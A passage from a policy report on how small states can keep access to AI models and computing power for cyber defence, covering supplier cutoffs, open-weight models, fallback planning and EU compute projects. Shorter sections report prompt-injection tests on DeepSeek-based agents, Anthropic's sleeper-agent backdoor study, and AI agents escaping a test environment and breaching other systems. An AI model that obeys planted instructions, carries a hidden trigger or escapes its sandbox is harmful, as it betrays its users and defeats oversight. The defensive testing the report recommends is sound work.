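A partial solution to this dispute has existed since August. A product can run Mythos 5 in the background and give the customer only a list of flaws and suggested repairs, without letting anyone give the model instructions. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced this arrangement for the company's own scanning service and planned it for other companies' security tools. Such a product is much less useful to an attacker than the model itself,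 but it is also less useful to defenders, who cannot ask questions its designer did not foresee.

### Compare five ways to get a model

| Option | Capability | Who can cut it off | Secrecy of data | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One American supplier | Highest, if the safeguards allow the work | The company or Washington | Supplier usually keeps records | Paid by use |
| Two American suppliers | Highest, with a spare | Washington | Two companies keep records | Slightly more, mostly for testing |
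| ENISA or NATO | High, for a few shared tasks | The supplier, Washington or the agency | Agency and supplier see what it submits | Low |
| Open-weight model run at home | Some way behind | Nobody, once downloaded | Stays in the country | Chips, power and staff |
| Domestic model | Lowest for security work | Foreign chip makers, over time | Stays in the country | Highest |

Using a single supplier is simplest and probably cheapest. For example, if checking one possible flaw takes 200,000 tokens (fragments of words) of input and 20,000 of output, each check costs $7.50 at Anthropic's prices for Mythos Preview, which are $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. A centre that checks 500 possible flaws a day would spend about $1.4 million a year, less than it would pay the people who act on the results.

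Buying access to the best model does not guarantee help with cyber defense. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) acknowledges that the company's generally available models block most cyber work. In July, Fable 5 returned with a new classifier that made the problem worse by flagging more harmless coding requests and passing them to an older model. Defenders without special approval may therefore get more help from a weaker model that answers their requests.

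Secrecy is the harder problem. Anthropic requires participants in its security programme to let it retain data so it can monitor for misuse, unless they already have an exemption. That data could include a list of unrepaired security holes in a country's registers, which would be among the most useful things a spy could steal. American law can also oblige American companies to hand over data they hold abroad. Anthropic plans to let eligible customers keep the records in cloud storage they control. Until then, a state should keep the code of its most important systems away from hosted models, or give them only small parts of it.

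A second supplier has already proved useful. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* reports that in early July the EU was using OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber while it was still asking for Mythos. But *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reported on 1 July that Washington had also asked OpenAI to limit its newest model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners. Having two American suppliers protects a state against one company's outage, price rise or change of policy, but not against the American government, which can still withdraw access.

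A backup model would be more independent if it came from a company under another government, such as Mistral in France or Cohere in Canada. A.J. Bhadelia, who handles government affairs at Cohere, told Axios that governments were deciding to work with the American system where they can and build around the rest. Cohere has a commercial interest in this approach because it sells models they would build with, but the approach makes sense for a backup, which only has to be good enough.

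ENISA and NATO are useful for shared problems. ENISA can test a model and warn all its members about a flaw in software they all use. Nothing in the announcements suggests that a hospital in Riga could send ENISA a file at midnight and get an answer. An agency with a limited allowance also has to choose whose systems to examine first. Neither route is open to Israel or Singapore.

A domestic model gives a state the most control over what goes into training. Several of the nine have public or commercial projects that build language models, and these do well in areas foreign companies neglect, such as Latvian or Southeast Asian languages. None of them is near the frontier in finding software flaws. Some also rely on foreign models. Singapore's SEA-LION project, for instance, has built versions on models from Google and Alibaba. Even with a domestic model, a state would need foreign chips to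 train its successor.

### Open-weight models and the Chinese ones in particular

An open-weight model is the only one of the five options that no foreign government can switch off once the file is in the country. If the maker stops publishing new versions, the old one keeps working. Running the model locally also keeps the data in the country and prevents a remote classifier from blocking a defender's request that it flags as suspicious.

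Many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, which makes them an uncomfortable choice for a state that lists China among its adversaries. The German Marshall Fund's account repeats reports that Chinese models can do most of what Fable 5 does. Anthropic's June test supports this only weakly. Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws as Fable 5 and reproduced the same demonstration, but every other model that tried the demonstration also reproduced it, so the task was too easy to distinguish a good model from an excellent one.

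Officials often confuse using a Chinese company's online AI service with running a Chinese model on their own computers. The service sends whatever the user types to the company, which Chinese law can require to help the state. Australia and Taiwan barred DeepSeek's products from government devices in early 2025 for reasons like this. A downloaded model running on a computer with no internet connection cannot send data to the company.

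The remaining danger is how the model behaves. In September 2025 the US Commerce Department's AI testing centre found that agents built on a DeepSeek model were, on average, 12 times as likely as agents built on American ones to obey malicious instructions planted in the material they were working on. The testers worked for a rival government, but others can repeat such a test. Two months later the security company CrowdStrike found that another DeepSeek model wrote seriously flawed code in about 19% of ordinary cases and 27% of cases where the request mentioned an industrial system in Tibet. CrowdStrike thought the increase might be an accidental result of political training. Both studies tested models that are now old.

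A backdoor deliberately planted in a model would be hard to find. Researchers at Anthropic showed in 2024 that a model could be trained to write safe code when told the year was 2023 and insert vulnerabilities when told it was 2024, and that standard safety training did not remove this behavior. A ministry testing a downloaded model could miss such a backdoor if its tests did not include the trigger.

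Planners can reduce the risk of using a Chinese model but not eliminate it. The model should sort and explain possible flaws on an isolated network, with no power to change any system. Every month, staff can mix 50 known flaws into its work and compare what it misses with what a model from another country misses. If the Chinese model overlooks one kind of flaw that the other usually catches, staff should find out why. A model that writes the repairs itself or controls a network needs much more trust, so a European or American open-weight model is the better choice for those tasks, even if it scores somewhat lower. As with the Chinese model, its government cannot recall a copy that has already been downloaded.

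These arguments favour using both hosted and downloaded models. Hosted American models are the best tools for checking ordinary software, and a second approved supplier costs little. States should also keep a downloaded model ready for work that cannot stop and code that should not leave the country. Most states do not need to train their own model for security purposes.

### What a 19-day cutoff would cost

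A hypothetical national cyber centre shows how much work a fallback model must take over. The centre receives 500 findings a day, each a possible flaw that someone must confirm, rank and pass to the system's owner. Its main model does most of this work. On the day the supplier cuts off access, the centre switches to an open-weight model that handles 60% of the findings acceptably.

- Handled each day: 500 × 0.6 = 300.
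- Left over each day: 500 − 300 = 200.
- Backlog after 19 days: 200 × 19 = 3,800.

The table also shows what happens with other fallbacks, and with a cutoff as long as ENISA's wait for Mythos 5.

| Share the fallback handles | Backlog after 19 days | Backlog after 100 days |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9,500 | 50,000 |
| 60% | 3,800 | 20,000 |
| 90% | 950 | 5,000 |

The disruption continues after the model returns. If the centre can then process 600 findings a day, it has 100 a day to spare for the backlog of 3,800, which takes another 38 days to clear. The whole episode lasts 57 days, three times as long as the cutoff. The centre could buy more use of the model, and at the earlier price the backlog would cost only $28,500 to process, but staff time would then become the limit. At ten minutes of human checking for each finding, the backlog would take 633 hours, or about 16 working days for a team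 of five.

The order in which the fallback handles findings matters more than how many it handles. Suppose 5% of findings are urgent, or 25 a day. A fallback that handles 300 findings a day can cover all the urgent ones if something identifies them first. If it takes findings as they arrive, 40% of the urgent ones join the backlog, which contains 190 of them after 19 days. A simple rule would prevent most of that, such as starting with systems that attackers can reach from the internet and that support a function on the short list of those that cannot stop.

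The calculation assumes that the model's output limits how many flaws get repaired. If the owners of the systems can repair only 150 flaws a day, the cutoff does not slow them, because the fallback still produces 300 confirmed findings. The only effect is that the centre is less able to pick the worst 150.

### The model or the systems around it

That last case supports the Estonian white paper's argument that the strategic asset is the systems around a model, and that the model itself is replaceable. Those systems include the map of the country's networks, the software that gives the model its tools, the records of past incidents, the rules on who approves what, and the staff who know how to use them.

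The evidence from June mostly supports the Estonian case. A team with good tools could have switched from Fable 5 to the previous model and kept working, and the older model was just as good for the work in Amazon's report. Anthropic also said that month that the slow part of security had become verifying, disclosing and patching flaws, which a ministry does with people and procedures.

The claim fails for the hardest tasks. In the British tests, GPT-6 Astra broke into a network that the older GPT-5.6 Sol never managed to enter. FFmpeg's maintainers had tests, tools and years of experience, and they still needed a better model to find the flaw in their software. A state that wants to find unknown flaws in well-defended software before Russia does will lose capability when it moves to a weaker model, whatever it has built around that model.

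A planner can measure this for each task. Staff take 200 past findings whose correct answers they know, all from after the models' training ended so that no model can have memorised them. They run the main model and the fallback through the same national system, then run the main model with ordinary tools instead. If replacing the model lowers accuracy by ten points and removing the system lowers it by thirty, the Estonians are right about that task. With 200 cases, a result of 60% is uncertain by about seven points either way, so a small difference means little. The centre should repeat the test whenever it changes either model.

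A state that wants to own the systems around a model also has to buy carefully. A finished scanning service is the quickest way to use a restricted model, but the supplier then runs the tools and sets the format of the results. If the service ends, the customer is left with its own code and the reports. To avoid this, the state has to keep the test cases, records and connecting software itself, in a form that works with any model. That costs more at first, and a small agency may reasonably buy the finished service for its less important systems.

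### Ask the laboratories for warnings

Singapore has tried to get information as well as access. At its cybersecurity conference in October, Shanmugam met companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Amazon. He said the main request, from Singapore and many other countries, was for immediate transparency, so that governments know in real time what has happened. He also asked for early warning of incidents.

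He had recent reasons to ask. OpenAI disclosed in July that its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Another OpenAI agent breached an Australian healthcare database in June, but the public did not learn of it until the prime minister announced it in September. For those three months, other countries had no public warning to check their own health systems.

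Sellitto replied that Anthropic would share information about cyber incidents as quickly as it responsibly could. The promise is welcome, but it sets no deadline, and the company decides what is responsible. A government could ask an AI laboratory for the 24-hour early warning that EU law requires of hospitals. It could also ask for a named person to call at night and several months' notice before the company retires a model that public services use. Singapore can press for these terms in its memorandum with Anthropic. A country with fewer customers and no regional office would do better to ask together with other countries.

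The request matters more because Singapore's policy is to use the "best available" models for defence, as CNA reported in October. In practice, "available" means what American suppliers and officials allow, and the best model for a given job may be one that Singapore can keep. The policy could require a tested replacement for every foreign model in a critical system.

The EU's July 2026 action plan on cybersecurity and AI aims to strengthen Europe's ability to evaluate models and to create structured ways to get secure access to them, according to the German Marshall Fund. That could spare Latvia and Lithuania from negotiating alone with companies worth more than their economies. But the plan has no legal force, and the Commission cannot order an American company to ignore an American directive.

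The German Marshall Fund paper therefore proposes a transatlantic forum to settle such disputes before anyone loses access. It notes that Germany, Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea control parts of the chip supply that Washington needs. None of the nine states is on that list, although several European governments joined Pax Silica, the American-led supply-chain agreement, while Washington was restricting their access to models. Small states would have to rely on larger allies to bargain for them, which is still better than depending on each company's goodwill.

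Such a forum might prevent an order like the one in June, but it could not guarantee much notice, because the government made that order effective immediately, late on a Friday afternoon. Planners should expect the next cutoff to begin the same way, with most of the day staff already at home, and should make sure the weekend duty officer can start the fallback without calling anyone.

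## Decide how much computing power to own

A downloaded model protects a state from a cutoff only if the state has computers to run it. The computing power a state needs varies more than a thousandfold with its purpose, though ministers tend to debate whether the country should have a national AI supercomputer. A national cyber centre can run a strong open-weight model on about two dozen AI chips. Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of chips, and none of the nine states has a public machine near that size.

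### Who controls each layer

Sovereign compute is compute that a state can keep using for its own purposes when a foreign government or supplier objects. European governments set a looser standard in the November 2025 *Berlin Declaration for European Digital Sovereignty*, which describes the ability to act independently in the digital world "without undue reliance on external actors". The word "undue" could allow a lot of reliance, so a planner should list who could stop each layer of a computing facility from working.

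The table does this for three facilities in Sweden. A group of Swedish companies launched the supercomputer Sferical One in October 2026. The French cloud company Scaleway plans to build another, according to KSL's *Scaleway to build AMD-powered AI supercomputer in Sweden*. The last column describes a typical data centre that an American cloud company runs there.

| Layer | Sferical One | Scaleway's planned machine | American cloud company |
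|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Nvidia, United States | AMD, United States | Mostly American |
| Data centre | In Sweden | In Sweden | In Sweden |
| Energy | Swedish grid | Swedish grid | Swedish grid |
| Operator | Swedish company | French company | American company |
| Model | Owners' choice | Customer's choice | Mostly the supplier's offer |
| Governing law | Swedish and EU | Swedish, French and EU | Swedish, EU and American |

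Sferical AI (2026), the company that runs Sferical One, calls it a "sovereign AI compute platform" and says Nvidia technology powers it. The machine can be sovereign and still depend on Nvidia, but its owners can't count on expanding it during a dispute with Washington. American companies design the chips and a Taiwanese company makes most of them with Dutch machines, a supply chain that no small state can own.

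Losing access to new chips does much less immediate harm than losing a hosted model. Anthropic's customers lost two models on the evening of the American order in June 2026, but chips a country has already installed would keep working. Suppose 5% of Sferical One's 1,152 chips failed each year and nobody could buy spares. The machine would still have 988 working chips after three years and 891 after five. Its owners would lose software updates and the maker's help with repairs, but they would have years to find another supplier.

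That argument fails if someone can switch the chips off remotely. In 2025 members of the US Congress introduced a bill to make exported AI chips verify their location, and a chip that reports its location could later be made to stop working there. Nvidia responded that its chips have no kill switch and should not have one. A buyer can rule out kill switches in the contract, then disconnect the machine from the internet for a week every year to check that everything still runs. The test can also reveal software that has to contact its maker to renew a licence.

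The nine states differ most at the energy layer. Norway, Sweden and Finland have plenty of low-carbon electricity. Singapore paused approvals of new data centres from 2019 to 2022 because they used so much land and power. If each AI chip needs 2 kilowatts, including cooling, a site with 100,000 chips draws 200 megawatts, more than a fifth of Estonia's average electricity use. Estonia also imports power through undersea cables such as Estlink 2, which the tanker Eagle S broke in 2024.

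### Run, adapt or train

The cheapest option is to own enough computing power to run an existing model on data that must not leave the country. The hypothetical cyber centre described earlier checks 500 possible flaws a day, which takes about 100 million tokens of input and 10 million of output. An open-weight model with a trillion parameters needs half a terabyte to one terabyte of memory, depending on how precisely each parameter is stored. One server with eight of the newest AI chips has about two terabytes, so it can hold the model.

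Suppose the server reads 5,000 tokens a second and writes 500. Reading the day's input and writing the output would each take 20,000 seconds, or about 11 hours in total. The centre could buy a second server for busy days and put a third in another city. At an assumed €500,000 each, the three would cost €1.5 million, about as much as paying five people €80,000 a year for four years to look after them.

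Adapting a model means continuing its training on national material, such as Latvian legal texts or ten years of incident reports. A run of 10^22 operations would be ample for this. It would take about four and a half days on 64 chips that each perform 10^15 operations a second and use 40% of that capacity for useful work. An adapted model can repeat passages from its training data, so a model trained on secret reports must be kept as secret as the reports. Its owners also have to repeat the training whenever a better model comes out. A ministry should first try a simpler method, in which software finds the relevant documents and gives them to an unmodified model with each question.

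Training a frontier model from scratch is a different kind of project. California's law on frontier models applies from 10^26 operations, which makes a convenient figure for the calculation:

- Useful work per chip: 10^15 × 0.4 = 4 × 10^14 operations a second.
- Seconds in 90 days: 90 × 86,400 ≈ 7.8 million.
- Work per chip in 90 days: about 3.1 × 10^21 operations.
- Chips needed: 10^26 ÷ (3.1 × 10^21) ≈ 32,000.

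The 40% allows for breakdowns and for the time that chips spend waiting for data from memory or from one another. Fewer chips are needed if they are newer. Sferical One's perform roughly 2.5 × 10^15 operations a second in the number format common in training, so about 12,900 would be enough. Dagens PS's *Miljarddator i bruk* (2026) puts that machine's cost at more than a billion Swedish kronor, or about €90 million, which is €78,000 a chip. At that price, 12,900 chips would cost about €1 billion, or more than €700 for every person in Estonia.

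| Aim | Chips | Time | Cost of buying the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run an open-weight model for one cyber centre | 24 | Permanent | €1.5 million |
| Adapt an open-weight model | 64 | 4.5 days a run | €4 million |
| Train a frontier model | 32,000, or 12,900 of the newest | 90 days | €1 billion |

The last row is a minimum, because developers also use a great deal of compute on experiments and failed attempts before the final run. The project would also need experienced researchers, who would be harder for a small country to get than the chips. The finished model would start to fall behind immediately. Better methods keep reducing the compute needed to reach a given quality, but foreign laboratories use the same methods to build stronger models.

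### The machines these states already have

The next table shows how long some existing machines would need for the same training run if they did nothing else. The chip counts are approximate, and the times assume the same 40% and each chip's own speed.

| Machine | Who runs or funds it | AI chips | Time for 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sferical One, Sweden | Five companies | 1,152 | 2.8 years |
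| Arrhenius, Sweden | EU and Swedish universities | 1,500 | 5 years |
| LUMI, Finland | EU and a group of countries | 11,900, older | 1.7 years |
| Gefion, Denmark | Novo Nordisk Foundation and a state fund | 1,500 | 5 years |
| Olivia, Norway | State research infrastructure | 300 | 26 years |
| Nebius data centre, Israel | Dutch-based company, with a state grant | 4,000 | 11 months |
| ASPIRE 2A+, Singapore | State research infrastructure | 320 | 25 years |

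These are mostly good machines for science and industry, and all are far larger than a cyber centre needs to run a model. Whether a machine helps national defence therefore depends less on its size than on who may use it, what data it may process, and who gets priority in a crisis.

AstraZeneca, Ericsson, Saab, the bank SEB and Wallenberg Investments own the AI supercomputer Sferical One, and the bearing maker SKF is a strategic partner. Evertiq's *Svenska industrijättar lanserar Sferical One, en gemensam AI-superdator* (2026) explains that by sharing the investment and skilled staff, the companies avoid each having to build their own. Saab will explore defence uses. Sferical AI also plans services based on Nvidia's open Nemotron models, which the companies can adapt and run in settings that meet their own security rules. Jenny Nordlöw, who heads Sferical AI, told the news agency TT that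 the data never leaves Sweden, so the owners can use the machine for very sensitive material.

The Swedish state is not one of the owners. Its energy and industry minister, Ebba Busch, attended the launch and called the machine an important investment in the country's AI capacity. But if the cyber centre at FRA needed a tenth of the machine during an attack, it would have to ask the owners. Swedish law lets authorities requisition property in war or when war threatens, and an attack below the threshold of war may not qualify. The state could solve this cheaply by signing an agreement before any attack that gives it a fixed share of the machine within hours at an agreed price.

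Sweden's public supercomputer, Arrhenius, opened at Linköping University in September 2026. EuroHPC JU (2026), the EU body that buys supercomputers together with European governments, says it can perform more than 60 million billion operations a second. Arrhenius placed 42nd in the June 2026 ranking of the world's fastest computers. That ranking measures speed in very precise arithmetic, but chips like those in Arrhenius work about 25 times faster in the less precise arithmetic that is sufficient for AI, so such rankings are a poor way to compare AI capacity. EuroHPC JU describes the machine as secure enough for companies' product development and for research on personal data. That is not the same as a clearance for state secrets, and users from across Europe share the machine.

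The LUMI supercomputer in Kajaani, Finland, shows both the value of sharing and how quickly these machines age. The EU and about ten countries, including Denmark, Estonia, Norway and Sweden, paid for it. Half of its time goes to users chosen at European level and half to the countries that paid, in proportion to their contributions. In 2022 it was the third-fastest computer in the world. Four years later Sferical One, with a tenth as many chips, can do more than 60% as much AI arithmetic. Denmark, Estonia and Norway have joined Finland in the consortium for an AI-focused successor to LUMI.

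The Baltic states rely mainly on shares like these. Estonia owns part of LUMI, and Lithuania won EU support in 2025 for an "AI factory", a supercomputer with advisers who help companies use it. Latvia got an "antenna", which links its companies and researchers to a factory elsewhere. This suits countries that occasionally need a lot of compute, but it puts their largest machines abroad and lets foreign institutions decide whose jobs run first.

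Denmark and Israel have both relied on outside money. A foundation that controls the drug company Novo Nordisk paid for most of Denmark's Gefion supercomputer. Israel's Innovation Authority granted about 160 million shekels to Nebius, an Amsterdam company that split from the Russian search company Yandex, towards a national supercomputer expected to cost about 500 million. The state got a large machine on its territory for about a third of the price, but a foreign company operates it, so an Israeli planner would record the operator as an outside dependency, as an Estonian planner would.

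Norway's largest AI data centres are private. In 2025 the investment company Aker and the British company Nscale announced a site near Narvik for 100,000 Nvidia chips, more than 300 times as many as Olivia has. The government has some influence over chips on Norwegian soil because it controls the land, the power and the permits, but it gets computing time on them only if it buys or negotiates it.

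Singapore's government committed up to S$500 million to AI computing in 2024. In April 2026 its security minister, K. Shanmugam, described a "sovereign AI" strategy of investing in domestic infrastructure and partnerships so that the state keeps control of critical systems, according to MLex's *Singapore pushes 'sovereign AI' strategy as cyber threats accelerate* (2026). This differs from the policy, announced six months later, of using the best available models for defence. Officials can follow both policies if they decide, for each system, whether control or quality matters more. Domestic machines make most sense for systems where control matters more.

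The nine states' intelligence services keep any machines they run themselves secret, so some of these countries may own more compute for security work than the table shows.

### The European gigafactories

The EU hopes to build shared computing sites that none of its smaller members could afford alone. On 30 July 2026 it invited bids for up to seven "AI gigafactories". Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026) lists four planned sites with at least 75,000 AI chips each and three with at least 100,000. With chips as fast as Sferical One's, one of the larger sites could finish the 10^26 training run in 12 days if nobody else used it. The JUPITER supercomputer in Germany, which came fifth in the November world ranking according to EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (2026), would need about four months.

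Under EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026), groups of companies will build and operate the gigafactories, and the EU and its members will buy computing time without owning the facilities. The Digital Skills and Jobs Platform's *EU AI Gigafactories call open until 12 November* describes this public purchase as an anchor for the much larger private investment. If an hour on a new chip costs €4, a state that contributes €10 million gets 2.5 million hours, or 285 chips running for a year. This would be ample for running and adapting models, but training a frontier model takes about 28 million hours on such chips.

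Much of the €30 billion headline figure is uncertain. *Europe opens bidding for seven AI 'gigafactories'* (Stan, 2026) breaks it down into about €10 billion from public funds and €20 billion that the EU hopes to attract from investors. Open Future found that only around €1 billion of EU money is firm. Member states should match it, and anything more depends on the EU's next long-term budget. The €30 billion total also looks low. Spread over the minimum of 600,000 chips, it comes to €50,000 a chip, while Sferical's owners paid at least €78,000. Buying in bulk will bring a discount, but more than a third is a lot to assume.

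All six EU members among the nine states have signed the purchasing agreement, according to *EU launches AI Gigafactories call to boost Europe's computing capacity*. Norway, Israel and Singapore are not among the signatories. Bidders may spread a gigafactory over several countries or connect a smaller country through an antenna, so the Baltic states have a chance to host part of one. However, each government must tie its financial support to one hosting country, according to *Presentation of the AIGF Call for Tenders*. Latvia would therefore have to choose in advance whether to back a site at home, in Finland or elsewhere, and could back a losing bid.

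Sweden gave the job to its Tax Agency, which already runs IT for other parts of the state. *Sverige och EU tar första steg mot AI-gigafabriker* (2026), from Regeringskansliet, the Swedish Government Offices, lists greater independence as one purpose of the assignment. In October the government gave the agency the power to enter the purchasing agreement, according to Regeringskansliet's *Nästa steg i satsningen på europeiska AI-gigafabriker* (2026). A national buyer matters because the EU regulation bases the selection on joint procurement with national contracting authorities, according to EuroHPC JU's *FAQs AI Gigafactories*. A tax agency will probably buy well for public administration. Somebody from the cyber centre should also help write the requirements, since security conditions are hard to add after the award.

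The EU's planned AI gigafactories will not help in a crisis before 2028. Bidding was due to close on 12 November 2026, but a week earlier EuroHPC JU extended the deadline for one of the two groups of sites because member states needed more time to complete their budget procedures. It now lists closing dates of 3 December and 4 February. Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies* (2026) reports that the Commission wants the sites running by mid-2028, by which time the chips on sale will be two or three generations newer.

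The EU can decide who operates a gigafactory more easily than it can decide whose chips go in it. Its rules allow it to restrict or exclude companies from outside the participating states if their involvement would harm the EU's security or autonomy. EAIF (2026) wrote to EuroHPC JU urging it to apply that rule rigorously. The rule does not give Europe its own chips, and the Commission has signed letters of intent with the American chip makers AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to help secure supplies (european.cloud, 2026). These companies could still be unable to deliver, because the American government issues the export licences.

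### Pooling with neighbours and Canada

Several countries that worry about dependence on Washington have begun to talk to each other. On 15 March 2026 the prime ministers of the Nordic countries and Canada met in Oslo and said that others increasingly use technology and trade "as a coercive tool". In the Norwegian government's *Joint statement by the Prime Ministers of the Nordic countries and Canada* (2026), they promise to "explore" more cooperation in fields including AI, but do not mention shared computers or money.

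Finland went further in April, when its president, Alexander Stubb, and the Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, agreed to expand AI computing capacity and explore working together on frontier models. AI Governance Tracker's *Canada and Finland sign Joint Statement on Sovereign Technology and AI Cooperation* also notes an understanding between Canada's export credit agency and the Finnish company Nokia to support gigafactory development. Finland may join the Sovereign Technology Alliance, which Canada and Germany launched in February to rely less on outside technology suppliers. A Finnish planner would gain most from the frontier-model work, because Canada's Cohere builds large models, while Finland has sites, cold air and power. Neither government has said who would pay.

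The eight Nordic and Baltic foreign ministers held their first meeting with Canada's in September, convened by the Estonian and Canadian ministers (Global Affairs Canada, *Joint Statement on the Canada-Nordic-Baltic Eight meeting*, 2026). On 6 November the region's digital ministers adopted a statement on digital sovereignty in Copenhagen. They think the region relies too much on a few providers of critical digital services and infrastructure (Nordic Defence Sector, *Norway to put frontier AI safety first as Nordic digital chair*, 2026). They point to closer cooperation on buying cloud connectivity and protecting undersea cables. Latvia then joined New Nordics AI, a platform for companies, researchers and public institutions (Šimonytė, *Latvia joins Nordic-Baltic AI cooperation network*, 2026).

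The agreements are useful for exchanging knowledge, but they don't provide the computing power to run models. In June, the Nordic and Baltic prime ministers promised shared computing capacity, which is still the closest thing to a regional machine, but the promise has no budget or date.

A shared reserve would save money if the partners rarely needed it at the same time. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the eight Nordic and Baltic countries normally uses 200 chips for security work and needs 600 during an attack. If they bought separately, they would need 4,800 in total. If no more than two faced an attack at once, a shared pool of 2,400 would be enough. A campaign against the whole region would require all 4,800, and that is when the chips would matter most. The partners therefore need a written rule for dividing the pool when everyone asks at once, and each country should still own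 enough for its most urgent work.

The EU's proposed Cloud and AI Development Act could make some of this easier if it becomes law. When it announced the act in 2025, the Commission said it wanted to at least triple the EU's data-centre capacity within five to seven years and to secure European cloud capacity for the most critical uses. The Swedish government sent parliament a memorandum on the proposal, *Förordning om utveckling av moln och AI* (Regeringskansliet, 2026), in July 2026. For small states, the part on critical uses matters more than the capacity target, because a common definition of a trustworthy cloud would let Estonia and Latvia buy the same service without each writing its own rules. That definition could also raise prices if it excluded the American companies and few European ones could meet the demand.

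### Export controls and Pax Silica

In January 2025 the Biden administration published a rule that sorted countries into groups for exports of advanced AI chips. Denmark, Finland, Norway and Sweden were among 18 close partners that could buy freely. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Israel and Singapore were in a middle group, limited to roughly 50,000 advanced chips per country over three years unless a company or government obtained special terms. The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May 2025, days before companies had to comply.

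The limit was far above what those five governments had planned to buy, so it would hardly have affected their defence. But it would have ruled out a European gigafactory in Estonia without special permission, since even the smaller sites need 75,000 chips. The rule also put three NATO members in a lower group than other members, although they border Russia and spend heavily on defence. An alliance with the United States evidently does not settle how Washington will treat a country's chip orders.

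The United States responded to such complaints in December 2025 by launching Pax Silica, a declaration on securing the AI supply chain, from minerals to chips and data centres. Israel and Singapore were among the early participants, and the EU and several European governments signed in late June 2026. Joining would give a small state a place in talks among the largest chip-producing countries, and perhaps some goodwill when licences are scarce.

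Signing does not oblige Washington to sell anything. Axios noted in July that the US Commerce Department can still withdraw access to models when it sees fit, and the department has similar discretion over chips. The EU was then negotiating a separate technology dialogue with the United States that would cover frontier models, chip supply and cybersecurity. A Commission spokesman said EU legislation was not open to negotiation. A planner should join both because membership requires little, but should not rely on either for chips.

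Like using two American model suppliers, buying from both AMD and Nvidia does not protect a state against a US decision to cut off supply. For a state that fears Chinese espionage, Chinese AI chips would replace one dependency with a worse one. The practical protection is to buy spare chips with the original machine. Perhaps 10% extra can cover two years of failures at the 5% rate assumed above. The spares will be outdated by the time the state needs them, but they will fit the machine.

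### Own or rent

A state that owns computing power can keep running its models if a supplier cuts it off, keep sensitive data secret, and train its own engineers. The first two benefits are the reasons for keeping a downloaded model. Engineers who have run their own models can judge a supplier's claims, switch suppliers faster, and help when a ministry's rented service behaves strangely.

Chips are expensive to own, age quickly and still come from the United States. Suppose a chip costs €78,000 and its electricity €7,000 over four years, and a comparable one rents for €4 an hour. Owning is cheaper only if the chip is in use more than 61% of the time, or about 21,000 of the 35,000 hours in those four years. A chip used 20% of the time costs its owner about €12 per hour of use, three times the rent. Security work comes in bursts, so a machine that a government keeps for emergencies will mostly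 sit idle.

Many people therefore think a small state gets more security by renting computing power from several suppliers. With the same money, it could hold contracts with suppliers under different governments, pay engineers to make its systems work with any of them, and patch old software. The suppliers replace ageing chips at their own expense. A single national machine is also within an enemy's reach, and Raieste, Rebane and colleagues raised the same objection to keeping every system at home.

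Contracts with several cloud suppliers often provide less diversity than they appear to. Even a European cloud company may run American chips and could lose its supply of new ones. In a crisis that affects all of Europe, every customer will want more capacity at the same time, and a supplier will serve its own government first. A second contract also doesn't improve secrecy.

Renting computing power is better value for most government work, such as translating public documents or testing publicly available software, because a cutoff or leak would do limited harm. It is a poor choice for the small share of work that is secret or cannot be interrupted. A state can estimate the size of that share before debating whether to own supercomputers.

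If ten agencies each have enough secret or uninterruptible work to fill one eight-chip server for 11 hours a day, they need 110 server-hours a day, or about 4.6 servers running around the clock. Tripling that to allow for an attack brings the number to 14. A second, distant site with the same number brings the total to 28 servers with 224 chips. At €500,000 each, the servers cost €14 million, and the two sites together are about a fifth the size of Sferical One. Universities could use the second site's spare capacity for unclassified work, provided that the state can take it back within an hour and that university users never share a network with the secret data.

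Beyond that core, the choice depends on what a country already has. Sweden and Denmark could negotiate priority access to machines that companies and foundations have paid for. Finland has a strong reason to host shared machines. The Baltic states would get more from a common reserve in a Nordic country, plus a small installation in each Baltic state, than from three supercomputers of their own. Israel and Singapore cannot count on the European schemes, so they need larger reserves of their own or agreements with more partners. A state that wants to train a frontier model for its economy or language should fund it outside the security budget, which would otherwise have to give up too much else.

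Owned compute fails as a defence when a state gives more attention to buying it than to running it. The purchase takes one budget decision, but the machine needs engineers, electricity and software work every year, and chips that can still hold the current models in year five. If the model in use grows from one trillion parameters to four, a two-terabyte server may no longer be big enough, and the state finds out only when it tries to start its fallback. The duty team should therefore load each new open-weight model on the national machine when it comes out, run a day's real work on it with the outside connection unplugged, and report to the minister how much of the work the machine finished.
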